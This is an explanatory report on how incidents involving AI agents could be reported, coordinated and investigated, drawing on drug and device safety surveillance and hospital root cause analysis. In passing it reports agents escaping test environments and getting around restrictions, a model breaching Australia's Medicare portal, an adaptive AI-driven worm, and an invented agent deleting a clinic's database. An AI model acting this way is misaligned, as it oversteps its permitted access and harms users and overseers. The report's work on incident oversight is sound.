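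In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, which would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among departments and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. There has been no public sign of a launch since. The centre was meant to share information about security threats. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes it as a good first step that falls short of a system for reporting harm.

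The US government has done more about software vulnerabilities than about misbehaving agents. It created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) says is already taking in vulnerabilities from several industries. The executive order behind it, printed in the Federal Register (2026), covers finding weaknesses in software and distributing patches, but not bad judgement by an agent.

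In October President Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By mid-November the task force had a subcommittee on incident reporting and response but no new rules (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). A system that only alerts the government would not replace a coordinator, because someone still has to call the victim and warn other companies. CISA is the obvious agency to do this, but it was not part of the project when Trump announced it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

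In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The six participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities, which the Forum says include model autonomy. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe any. The members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

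The channel may not carry news of misbehaving agents. OpenAI's staff saw the first escapes in May, but Anthropic, a fellow member, searched its own test runs for escapes only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. We can't see what the members told each other in private, but a warning in June would have given Anthropic the same reason to look. The Forum's scope would probably have allowed such a warning, so the more likely obstacle is that OpenAI's managers had not understood what their staff had seen.

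Most recently, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents when they signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and the United States did not. President Macron had said that participants in earlier talks wanted such alerts to travel faster, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The text sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

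| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Can a victim or deployer use it? | Does it cover accidents with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center | Working | Yes, anyone can report | Unclear; staff decide case by case |
| AI-ISAC | Proposed | Not yet | Probably not |
| Gold Eagle | Working | Some companies can | No |
| Super Intelligence Force's reporting system | Under construction | Not known | Possibly, as "other problems" |
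| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Working | No, six developers only | Possibly; its published examples are mostly attacks |
| Paris Call alerts | Promised | Not known | Not known |

### Agents that no company answers for

So far, responders have always had a developer to contact. But anyone can download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on a private computer. The developer then cannot see the requests or switch the model off.

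In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October 2026 memo to New York State, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting systems built around a few large developers will miss these agents. New York's RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power spent on training them. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how independently an agent works, where it is used and which tools it has. They also want reports from everyone along the supply chain, since the original developer may never hear of an incident.

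Imagine that the hosting firm's agent had run on such a model. A hobbyist had adjusted the model and uploaded the new version to a download site, and volunteers had written the scaffolding. When the agent deletes the clinic's database, nobody owes the firm a reply. A coordinator would still have people to contact:

- The volunteers could make the scaffolding ask for confirmation before it deletes anything.
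- The download site could put a warning on the model's page or remove the file, though copies would remain in use.
- The original developer could check whether its own version has the fault, and correct the next release.
- Other firms that run the same combination could take away its permission to delete.

The CERT Coordination Center already publishes notes about products whose makers have gone out of business or never answered, and sometimes it can only advise people to stop using the product. FLARE-AI can also send reports to sites that host models. The main difficulty is reaching the users, because a download site's operators may know how many people downloaded a file but not who they are.

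An agent that someone has released on purpose, or lost control of, is harder to deal with. A June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto worried Matias and Zhang more than the Hugging Face break-in did. It showed that freely available models, running locally, could drive a worm that "adapts its strategy as it spreads". Morris's worm used the same few tricks everywhere, so programmers could take apart one copy and tell everyone which security holes to close. A description of one copy of the Toronto worm might not help the next victim. Responders could still ask hosting companies and internet providers to disconnect infected machines. They could also look for the model itself, which would be conspicuous because a capable model is a very large file and needs a powerful computer. CERTs were created to do this work, and an AI company would have no special advantage at it.

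### Where coordinators are weak

A coordinator usually can't compel anyone to act. If a vendor ignores a software flaw, the CERT Coordination Center can threaten to publish it, and that is often enough. The threat is weaker with AI agents because the evidence is in the developer's logs, so the coordinator may have nothing to publish. According to CNAS (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those that stay within their own systems. The second kind includes most near misses. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take the Hugging Face case as evidence that the law should require more sharing.

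Compulsion can undermine the trust that coordinators depend on, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, so the warning calls for some caution, but security teams outside the AI industry have the same complaint. When the US government revived a council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, it left out the old council's protection against liability. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's security chief, Errol Weiss, said companies had relied on that protection to speak candidly.

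The main American protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is unreliable. It shields companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties when they share threat information with the government (Defense One, 2026), but it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and for several more days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026. Even when in force, it covers only signs of cyber threats and defences against them, so it probably wouldn't protect a company that reported its own agent's careless deletion.

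Funding is another problem. MITRE warned in a letter made public on 15 April 2025 that its government contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day. Security teams worldwide use the list, but one American agency, CISA, was paying for it. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the CVE board announced a foundation to make the list less dependent on one government, and other countries had a good reason to build their own lists.

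AISIRT faces the same risk because the US Defense Department sponsors the institute that houses it. A coordinator funded by developers might instead hesitate to publish warnings that embarrassed them. Joint funding by several governments and by companies that use agents would be safer but would take longer to arrange.

### A new body or a wider remit?

The argument for a new body is that existing response teams look for attackers. NIST has faced this problem while planning guidance. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) split AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. They proposed updating existing security practice for attacks and writing separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The voluntary process that CISA (2025) published for sharing AI incidents also focuses on cybersecurity. A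 specialist body could hire people who know how to read a model's chain of thought, and it would not have to record every accident on a form designed for break-ins.

Victims often don't know what kind of incident they have. A clinic may know only that its booking page has stopped working, and a wiki's moderators may know only that they have received thousands of strange edits. They would call whoever they normally call about computer trouble, and a separate AI body would hear of the case only after someone else had diagnosed it. Existing response teams also have contacts and night staff, which take years to build up. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues similarly for using existing information-sharing centres, although IT-ISAC is one of them and would lose out if a rival opened.

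Widening the remit of existing teams looks like the better choice, with specialists such as AISIRT helping on cases those teams can't work out. National teams would need to accept reports about an agent's behaviour even if nobody has attacked anything. Each large developer would need to give these teams a contact who can stop a run at any hour. Neither change requires a new institution, and both would have helped in the Medicare case. If accidents began to overwhelm the security work, governments could separate the two later.

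Companies that use agents would still lack a place to share information about ordinary accidents, which rarely need an emergency team. In an opinion article for SC Media, two founders of AIUC, which insures AI agents, call for a channel where companies can report failures anonymously and in a common format. Insurers would benefit from this data, but so would a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its file server.

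Coordinators also depend on somebody noticing an incident and deciding to report it. If a new version of a model made agents slightly more likely to delete the wrong file, thousands of companies might each lose a little data, restore it from a backup and tell nobody.

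## How does medicine detect harm from products already in use?

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected harm in one place, including doubtful ones, and search them for patterns. A doctor who sees liver failure in one patient taking a new drug can't know that forty other doctors have each seen a case in a patient taking the same drug. Companies that each lose a few files to the same AI agent are in a similar position.

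### Why trials miss rare harms

A company usually tests a new drug on a few thousand people before a regulator approves it. Suppose the drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it during the trials, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. The company would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one. An engineer who reruns an agent a hundred times can miss a rare deletion for the same reason. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail old people and patients who take several other medicines, and many end too early to catch harms that develop slowly.

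RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, against 1 of 4,633 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national system for reporting vaccine reactions had received 15 reports of the same condition. Health officials recommended a pause that month while they studied the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later research put the extra risk at roughly one infant in 10,000.

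Medical devices often reach patients with less testing than drugs, because American law lets many of them onto the market if they resemble an existing product. Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 AI-enabled devices to a registered prospective trial (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). High-risk devices face stricter requirements, but more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved during a ten-year period later had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

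### From the patient to the regulator

Suppose a 58-year-old woman starts a new arthritis drug and develops jaundice three weeks later. Her doctor suspects the drug, but she also drinks and has just finished a course of antibiotics. In the United States, neither the doctor nor the patient has to report the reaction, but either can report it to the drug's maker or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices.

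Once the maker hears about the case, the law obliges it to act. The federal regulation, which the government's online code publishes as eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, sets out roughly these steps:

1. The maker reviews the information, whether it came from a telephone call, a journal article or a foreign hospital.
2. It decides whether the event was *serious*, which includes death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects.
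3. It decides whether the event was *unexpected*, meaning that the drug's label does not list it. Liver failure is unexpected if the label mentions only abnormal liver tests.
4. If the event was both, the maker must report it within 15 calendar days. Other events can wait for a periodic report, which is quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual.
5. The maker investigates the urgent cases and sends new information within another 15 days. If it can't get any, it keeps a record of its attempts.

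The report identifies the woman by a code instead of her name. It includes her dose, the dates, her other medicines and the lot number of the pills. The FDA stores it with standard medical terms so that "jaundice" and "yellow skin" aren't recorded as separate problems.

Devices have their own deadlines, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists:

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
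| Drug maker | Serious and unexpected events | 15 calendar days |
| Drug maker | All other events | Quarterly for three years, then annually |
| Device maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 calendar days |
| Device maker | Events that require action to prevent substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Deaths (to the FDA and the maker) and serious injuries (to the maker) linked to a device | 10 working days |

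The rule on malfunctions requires device makers to report some near misses to the FDA. If an infusion pump stops and a nurse steps in before the patient is harmed, the maker may still have to report it. But hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, so the maker may never learn that the pump failed.

For years, drug reports went into a database called FAERS (the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System), and device reports went into one called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 the FDA launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, starting with drugs, vaccines and cosmetics. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. The new system publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. MAUDE takes in over two million device reports a year and is scheduled to move to the new system in 2026, according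 to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Companies' reporting duties stay the same, as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes.

Britain's equivalent, the Yellow Card scheme, began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Trust the Evidence's *The System for Reporting Adverse Drug Reactions should come with a Warning* describes the scheme's purpose as early warning. Doctors originally reported reactions on yellow cards, and patients can now report them too. New medicines carry a black triangle, which means that people should report every suspected reaction, however minor. For established medicines, the scheme is mainly for reporting serious reactions in adults.

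### Suspicion first, cause later

The woman's doctor needs only a suspicion to report her jaundice. The American drug regulation covers any event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", and device makers must report if their product "may have caused or contributed" to serious harm. Requiring stronger evidence would defeat the purpose, because the evidence that could confirm one doctor's suspicion is usually in other doctors' reports.

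Someone still has to judge afterwards whether the drug caused the harm. For a single case, assessors look at whether the timing fits, whether something else could explain the event, and whether a higher dose made it worse. They also check whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug (*dechallenge*) and whether it returned when the patient restarted it (*rechallenge*). The FDA's report has a field for each of these last two.

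The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses ten questions to turn these judgements into a score. The woman would get 2 points because the jaundice began after she took the drug, 1 because it faded when she stopped, and 1 because blood tests confirmed it. She would lose 1 because alcohol or the antibiotic could have caused it. Her total of 3 would make the drug a "possible" cause, the category for scores from 1 to 4. If her doctors ruled out the other causes, she would gain 2 points instead of losing 1, and her total of 6 would make the drug a "probable" cause.

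Restarting the drug, known as rechallenge, would add to the evidence, but doctors seldom do this when the drug may have damaged someone's liver. Repeating the test with an agent takes little effort and harms no one. The hosting firm whose agent deleted a dental clinic's database could restore a copy of the file server in an isolated environment and run the same tidying task several hundred times. It could then repeat the test with another model. If both models deleted the database, the misleading file name or the agent's permissions would be a better explanation than a peculiarity of the first model. Medicine has no equivalent of this comparison, since nobody can give the same patient two different drugs at the same moment and compare the results.

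Dechallenge is less informative for agents, because a rare fault can easily stay out of sight for a week after the firm changes models.

### Finding a signal among thousands of reports

*Signal detection* means searching many reports for a product and a harm that appear together more often than expected. One of the simplest methods is the *proportional reporting ratio*. Suppose a public body collects complaints about AI agents and has these:

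| | Deletion | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other models | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

Deletion makes up 30 of the 300 reports on model X, or 0.10, and 50 of the 2,000 reports on the other models, or 0.025. The ratio is 0.10 / 0.025 = 4. If model X had the same mix of complaints as the other models, 7 or 8 of its reports would be about deletion instead of 30.

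Small counts can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts add other conditions. A common rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the product and the harm were unrelated. For Model X it is about 42, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.6 to 6.2. Model X clearly passes, so someone should investigate.

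But this doesn't mean that model X deletes files four times as often as other models. It may even do so less often. Suppose we also knew how much people had used each:

| | Model X | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out | 10 million | 10 million |
| Deletion reports | 30 | 50 |
| Deletion reports per million tasks | 3 | 5 |
| Deletion as a share of all reports | 10% | 2.5% |

Per task, people report fewer deletions by model X than by its rivals. Its ratio is high because people make so few other complaints about it. An analyst with only the first table could not tell this case from one in which model X was dangerous. The FDA has the same difficulty with devices, and its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to calculate or compare rates of harm.

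There are other innocent explanations. Programmers may favour model X, and they have more files to lose than people who use an agent to book restaurants. Drug analysts face the same problem with medicines that doctors give mainly to very sick patients. Some reports may also be duplicates. In the FDA's device data, if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all report the same event, it produces four records.

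Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a post about a deletion by model X goes viral, and 60 more people report deletions they would not otherwise have reported. Deletion now makes up 90 of 360 reports on model X, and the ratio rises from 4 to 10 although the model hasn't changed. Suppose instead that the viral post is about a rival model and prompts 200 more deletion reports about that rival. Deletion then makes up 250 of 2,200 reports on the other models, and model X's ratio falls to 0.9, so its signal disappears even though all the original reports are still in the data.

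These effects are a risk for reports about agents, since one user's complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol drew millions of views. Analysts can recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the publicity, or compare model X only with other coding agents. Even with these corrections, they still need a count of how many tasks each model carried out.

Regulators therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate. The FDA lists the drug signals it is examining in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and a drug can appear there even if the agency has not concluded that it causes the harm. To find out whether it does, researchers use sources such as health records, which also cover people who took the product and were fine. Gailmard and colleagues point to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American system that can test a suspected harm repeatedly as new data arrive.

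### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions, then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. In the 19 studies that looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median share unreported was still 85%.

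The review is twenty years old, and some of the missing reports it counts would have been of little use, such as one more mild rash from a drug known to cause rashes. But serious reactions also went unreported.

Staff in American hospitals often didn't recognise an event as something to report. The Inspector General of the US health department took a nationally representative sample of patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The office identified which patients had come to harm, then asked the hospitals for their own incident reports.

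HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that the systems captured 14% of patient harm events. Staff did not consider another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff commonly reported but had missed this time. Reminders might help with those, but not with events that staff regard as a normal part of treatment.

The office repeated the exercise with patients who had left hospital in October 2018. It traced 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals had missed 49% of the events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 86%, because the later study also gave hospitals credit for events they had found through other kinds of monitoring. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives a similar explanation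 to the earlier study's, that hospitals used narrow definitions of harm, and adds that they investigated few of the events they did capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 captured events that hospitals had a legal or regulatory duty to report externally, and found that they had reported 5.

Companies that use agents will probably have the same trouble, since an employee who quickly restores a deleted file may not consider the deletion an incident.

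The proportional reporting ratio can still be accurate when many problems go unreported. If people reported 6% of every kind of problem with every model, the ratio would on average be the same as with complete reporting. Collecting a useful number of reports would take longer, since three reports would represent about 50 events. The ratio becomes misleading when people report one model's deletions more readily than another's.

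For this reason, publicity can help reporting as well as distort it. Essure, a contraceptive implant, went on sale in 2002, and for about a decade the FDA received few reports on it. Women who blamed it for pain and bleeding then organised on Facebook and encouraged each other to report. The FDA required its strongest warning in 2016, and the manufacturer, Bayer, ended American sales in 2018, citing falling demand. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, analysed 4,994 reports from the first ten months of 2018 alone. Neither the small number of early reports nor the later surge shows how often the implant failed.

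### When reports arrived and did not help

Surgical staplers cut tissue and seal it with rows of staples, and a misfire can leave a patient bleeding. In 2016, 84 reports of stapler problems went into MAUDE, the FDA's public database, while nearly 10,000 others went to a database that only the FDA could see.

A programme called alternative summary reporting let selected manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly spreadsheet in place of individual public reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed the programme's extent in 2019, including more than 480,000 injuries and malfunctions reported this way in 2017 alone. An FDA spokeswoman said the programme had let the agency review events more efficiently without losing quality. That may have been true for the FDA's staff, but the programme didn't help surgeons choose a stapler.

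The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports. But according to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing*, it kept allowing summary reporting through other exemptions, some of which it never made public. Kenner describes a new study in the medical journal *The BMJ*, which found that 57% of the summary reports described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem". Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

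AI developers will reasonably want to use summaries too, because a fault in a popular agent could produce thousands of nearly identical reports. A summary is adequate if it is public, gives the correct number of events and describes what went wrong. The device reports failed to meet each of these conditions at some point.

Late reports are another weakness. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers about 4.4 million initial reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within the 30 days allowed and 9% after more than 180 days. Another 15.5% lacked valid dates. The share of dated reports that were late was highest for high-risk devices, at 22.4%, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.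 According to Physician's Weekly, three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. The FDA might therefore have solved much of the problem by pressing those three companies.

### What changes when the product is an agent

A drug maker doesn't see what its pills do to patients and has to wait for someone to report a problem. The developer of a hosted model has the model's logs and knows how many tasks it carried out. In the invented example, anyone with those totals would have been able to see within minutes that people reported fewer deletions per task for model X than for its rivals.

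Developers still need reports even when they have logs. In the dental clinic's case, nothing in the log looked wrong until the receptionist called. Once her report reaches the developer, engineers can search the logs for the same pattern elsewhere, such as an agent deleting a file that another program had opened that day, and roughly estimate how often it happens. Anthropic's search of its old test runs began similarly, after news of another company's incident.

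However, a developer checking its own logs is judging its own product, and device makers' summary reports give reason to doubt that this works well. As a modest safeguard, each developer could publish the number of agent tasks its models carry out every month. Outside analysts could then calculate reports per million tasks, which nobody can do for most drugs or devices. This wouldn't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

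A more serious problem is that AI products change much faster than drugs. A drug is usually the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, so reports from 2010 still bear on a patient in 2026. A developer may replace a model within months, and the company that built a coding tool around it may change the tool every week. If the 30 deletion reports on model X are spread evenly over five versions of the model and three products built on it, each combination has two reports, which is below the usual minimum of three.

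Analysts could pool the versions first and separate them only after a signal appears. This works if the new versions inherit the fault, which is likely when they share training data and tools. Pooling will hide a fault that exists in only one version, so each report needs to include the exact version, just as a drug report needs to include the lot number. Longpre and colleagues found that most current forms for reporting AI flaws have no field for it. Britain's black triangle would also be worth copying. For the first weeks after a release, a developer could ask customers to report every unexpected action, including those that did no damage.

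### Proposals for AI reporting

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that regulators start by requiring only the companies that develop the main models to report a short list of severe events, while everyone else could report lesser harms voluntarily. They worry that a broader requirement would overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also want both mandatory and voluntary reports, as well as reports from the public, a standard classification of incidents and some automatic collection of technical data. They say that health care's reliance on voluntary reporting has led to missed incidents and data that can't be compared.

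A narrow reporting duty makes sense for incidents that need an immediate response, but it would produce poor data for signal detection. The proportional reporting ratio compares deletions with all other complaints. If developers had to report only catastrophic deletions, there would be nothing to compare them with. Medical device rules already contain a workable compromise, which requires manufacturers to keep a file of all complaints and check whether each one needs reporting. AI developers could do the same with messages to their support desks, report the severe cases individually and publish counts of the rest by type.

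Gailmard and colleagues would also have AI failures reported through existing systems where possible, so reports of a faulty AI medical device would go to the FDA. This saves people from filling out a second form, but the FDA's categories are not yet suited to AI failures. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports on stand-alone medical software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a scheme of problem codes that puts conventional programs and AI systems in the same top-level category. In openFDA data for April to August 2026, the code for a computer software problem appears 11,850 times, and the code for "no appropriate term available" appears 15,295 times.

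Some hospitals have started recording AI's involvement in their safety reports. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a flag that lets staff mark an event as involving AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Reviewers who understand both medicine and AI then help look for the cause. A separate inbox takes problems that didn't threaten anyone's safety. MedStar Health, another hospital group, has a similar option in its reporting system.

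Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's research centre on human factors, calls the flag "a weak solution". Staff can tick it only if they realise that AI was involved, but they may well blame something else, or may not notice the mistake at all. Ratwani cites a simulation in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, and 75% missed an error in the draft. Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke's programme, adds that patients and staff often don't know when AI has influenced care.

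The dental clinic's receptionist had the same problem, and a tick-box would not have helped her. Hospitals could rely less on people noticing that AI was involved by having the software mark each note it drafts with the model's name and version. A safety report about the patient could then copy that information automatically, even if the nurse filing it thought a colleague had made the mistake.

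## How should an agent incident be investigated?

Reports from many patients can show that a drug may be causing harm, but they seldom explain what happened to any one patient. Hospitals find that out by studying single cases closely, and after about thirty years they know how such studies go wrong. Someone investigating an agent often has a fuller record, because an agent works through text that companies can store, but several companies may each hold part of it.

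### Root cause analysis in hospitals

*Root cause analysis* traces an accident back from the last mistake to the conditions that made the mistake likely. Hospitals took the method from industry in the 1990s. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects them to complete an analysis within 45 business days of learning that a patient has unexpectedly died or been seriously harmed.

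Suppose a nurse sets a pump to deliver a painkiller at 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.0, and the patient stops breathing. The analysis would go roughly like this:

1. Once the patient is safe, staff set the pump aside with its memory intact and copy the records.
2. The hospital appoints a small team of people who know this kind of work but took no part in the event.
3. The team builds a timeline from the records and interviews the nurse, the nurse's colleagues and, ideally, the patient.
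4. At each point where something went wrong, the team asks why, and then asks why again. The nurse missed a decimal point. The ward has two models of pump, and only one inserts the point automatically. It has two because the hospital replaced its old pumps a few at a time.
5. The team writes down how each condition led to the harm. Here, mixing two models made a tenfold error more likely.
6. It recommends changes, names someone to carry out each one, and sets a date to check whether they worked.

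A team that stopped investigating once it found the missed decimal point would retrain the nurse, and the next nurse would face the same two models of pump. Safety specialists call retraining a weak action because it depends on people remembering what they learned, while buying a single model of pump is a strong action because it still works when the nurse is tired.

Hospitals mostly choose weaker actions. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) reviewed 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses in the Australian state of Victoria and rated only 8% strong and 48% weak. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) found that training was the most common solution at one American teaching hospital, where the same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses. One likely reason is that a team can arrange training itself, but new pumps have to come out of somebody else's budget. Peerally and colleagues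 (2017) also object to the name "root cause analysis" because it encourages people to look for one cause when there are usually several.

### Error and recklessness

Nurses are unlikely to describe their mistakes honestly if they could be fired for them, but a hospital can't promise to overlook everything. The usual compromise is a *just culture*, which David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out for hospitals in 2001. In a just culture, the hospital judges people by the choice they made, not by how much harm followed.

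Missing the decimal point is a human error, so the hospital supports the nurse and looks for the conditions that led to it. Skipping the second check on the pump because everyone on a busy ward skips it is *at-risk behaviour*, so the hospital coaches the nurse and finds out why the check is easy to skip. A nurse who knows the patient is in danger and silences the alarm anyway is reckless, and may face discipline. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will not prevent the next accident.

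The test applies easily to the people who run agents. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a test in which agents were getting around their restrictions. Other engineers who expected hacking in a hacking test might well have given the same advice. If OpenAI punished the on-call staff for that advice, the next engineer to notice something odd would have a reason not to write it down.

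### England's reforms

Under rules from 2015, English hospitals investigated every "serious incident", normally within 60 working days. NHS England replaced those rules in 2022 with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Each hospital now writes a plan listing the kinds of incident it will study in depth. It can handle others more briefly, for example through an *after action review*, in which the staff involved compare what they expected with what happened. Some cases, including deaths probably caused by problems in care, still require a full investigation.

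The framework also moves away from root cause analysis towards methods that examine how people, tasks, equipment and surroundings affect one another. If twenty patients fall on the same ward, the hospital will probably learn more from one study of all twenty falls than from twenty reports that each recommend more care. A company whose agents delete the wrong file every few weeks could also save effort by studying those incidents together. But an organisation that chooses which cases to investigate can avoid the embarrassing ones.

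England also has a national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which became independent of the NHS in October 2023. It can enter premises, seize documents and require people to answer questions. It does not assign blame, and the law stops it from disclosing most of what people tell it, so staff can speak more freely. Organisations may comment on a draft report but can't strike out passages. They must respond to its recommendations but don't have to follow them. Its independence is not secure, because a review for the government in July 2025 recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals.

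### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

Hospital investigators can use these methods on the people around an agent, but they have no ready list of what can go wrong inside the agent itself. Ezell and colleagues provide one, based partly on a scheme that aviation investigators use to trace crashes from a pilot's error back to the airline's management. Their list divides causes into three groups.

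*System factors* are present wherever the agent runs. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding. *Contextual factors* belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or a misleading web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the agent handled the job. It may have missed information, misunderstood it, chosen a poor action, or carried out a sound one incorrectly. Calling these errors "cognitive" does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

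A cognitive error comes closest to the harm, as the missed decimal point did, and system and contextual factors help explain it. Investigators need different evidence for each group:

| Group | Evidence that helps most |
|---|---|
| System factors | Documentation and change logs for the model and scaffolding; inputs and outputs of each scaffolding component |
| Contextual factors | The user's request; files and web pages the agent read; each tool's version, permissions, errors and state |
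| Cognitive errors | The chain of thought, compared with what the agent received and what it did |

Much of the information about an incident is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an initial report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The initial report should identify the exact model and tools, and include logs with private details removed. Companies should keep the complete logs, the change history and a record of what each tool looked like before and after the incident.

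Companies may not keep this evidence long enough. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. OpenAI took about 54 days to find its model's breach of Australia's Medicare portal. If a breach by a customer's agent took that long to find under a 30-day limit, the developer would already have deleted its copy of the logs.

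### The deleted database, from start to finish

The hosting firm whose agent deleted a dental clinic's database could use this framework as follows. The details are invented.

The receptionist calls at 4.20 p.m. The firm suspends the agent and restores the booking page from a backup. Before anyone closes the agent's session, an engineer copies its history, command log and permissions. The engineer also asks the model's developer and the company that sells the scaffolding to preserve their records.

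Two people who had no involvement with the agent then build the timeline. At 2.02 p.m. the employee asked the agent to "tidy this folder and remove anything we don't need". The agent listed 212 files. In its chain of thought, it described the clinic's database as "probably a leftover export", and a minute later it deleted that file and 36 others.

The investigators compare the list the model received with the server's own list and find that the scaffolding had removed the dates to save space. The dates would have shown that the database had changed four minutes earlier. Because the model never received them, it was not solely to blame for misunderstanding the file, though it could have checked whether another program was using it.

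To find out how much the dates mattered, the firm repeats the task on an isolated copy of the server, 2,000 times in each of three setups. Under that afternoon's conditions, the agent deletes the database 11 times. With the dates restored, it does so once. With the dates missing and a different developer's model, it does so 9 times. The difference between 11 and 1 is unlikely to be chance, so the missing dates made the deletion much more likely. There is little sign that the first model is worse than the other, since the difference between 11 and 9 could easily be chance.

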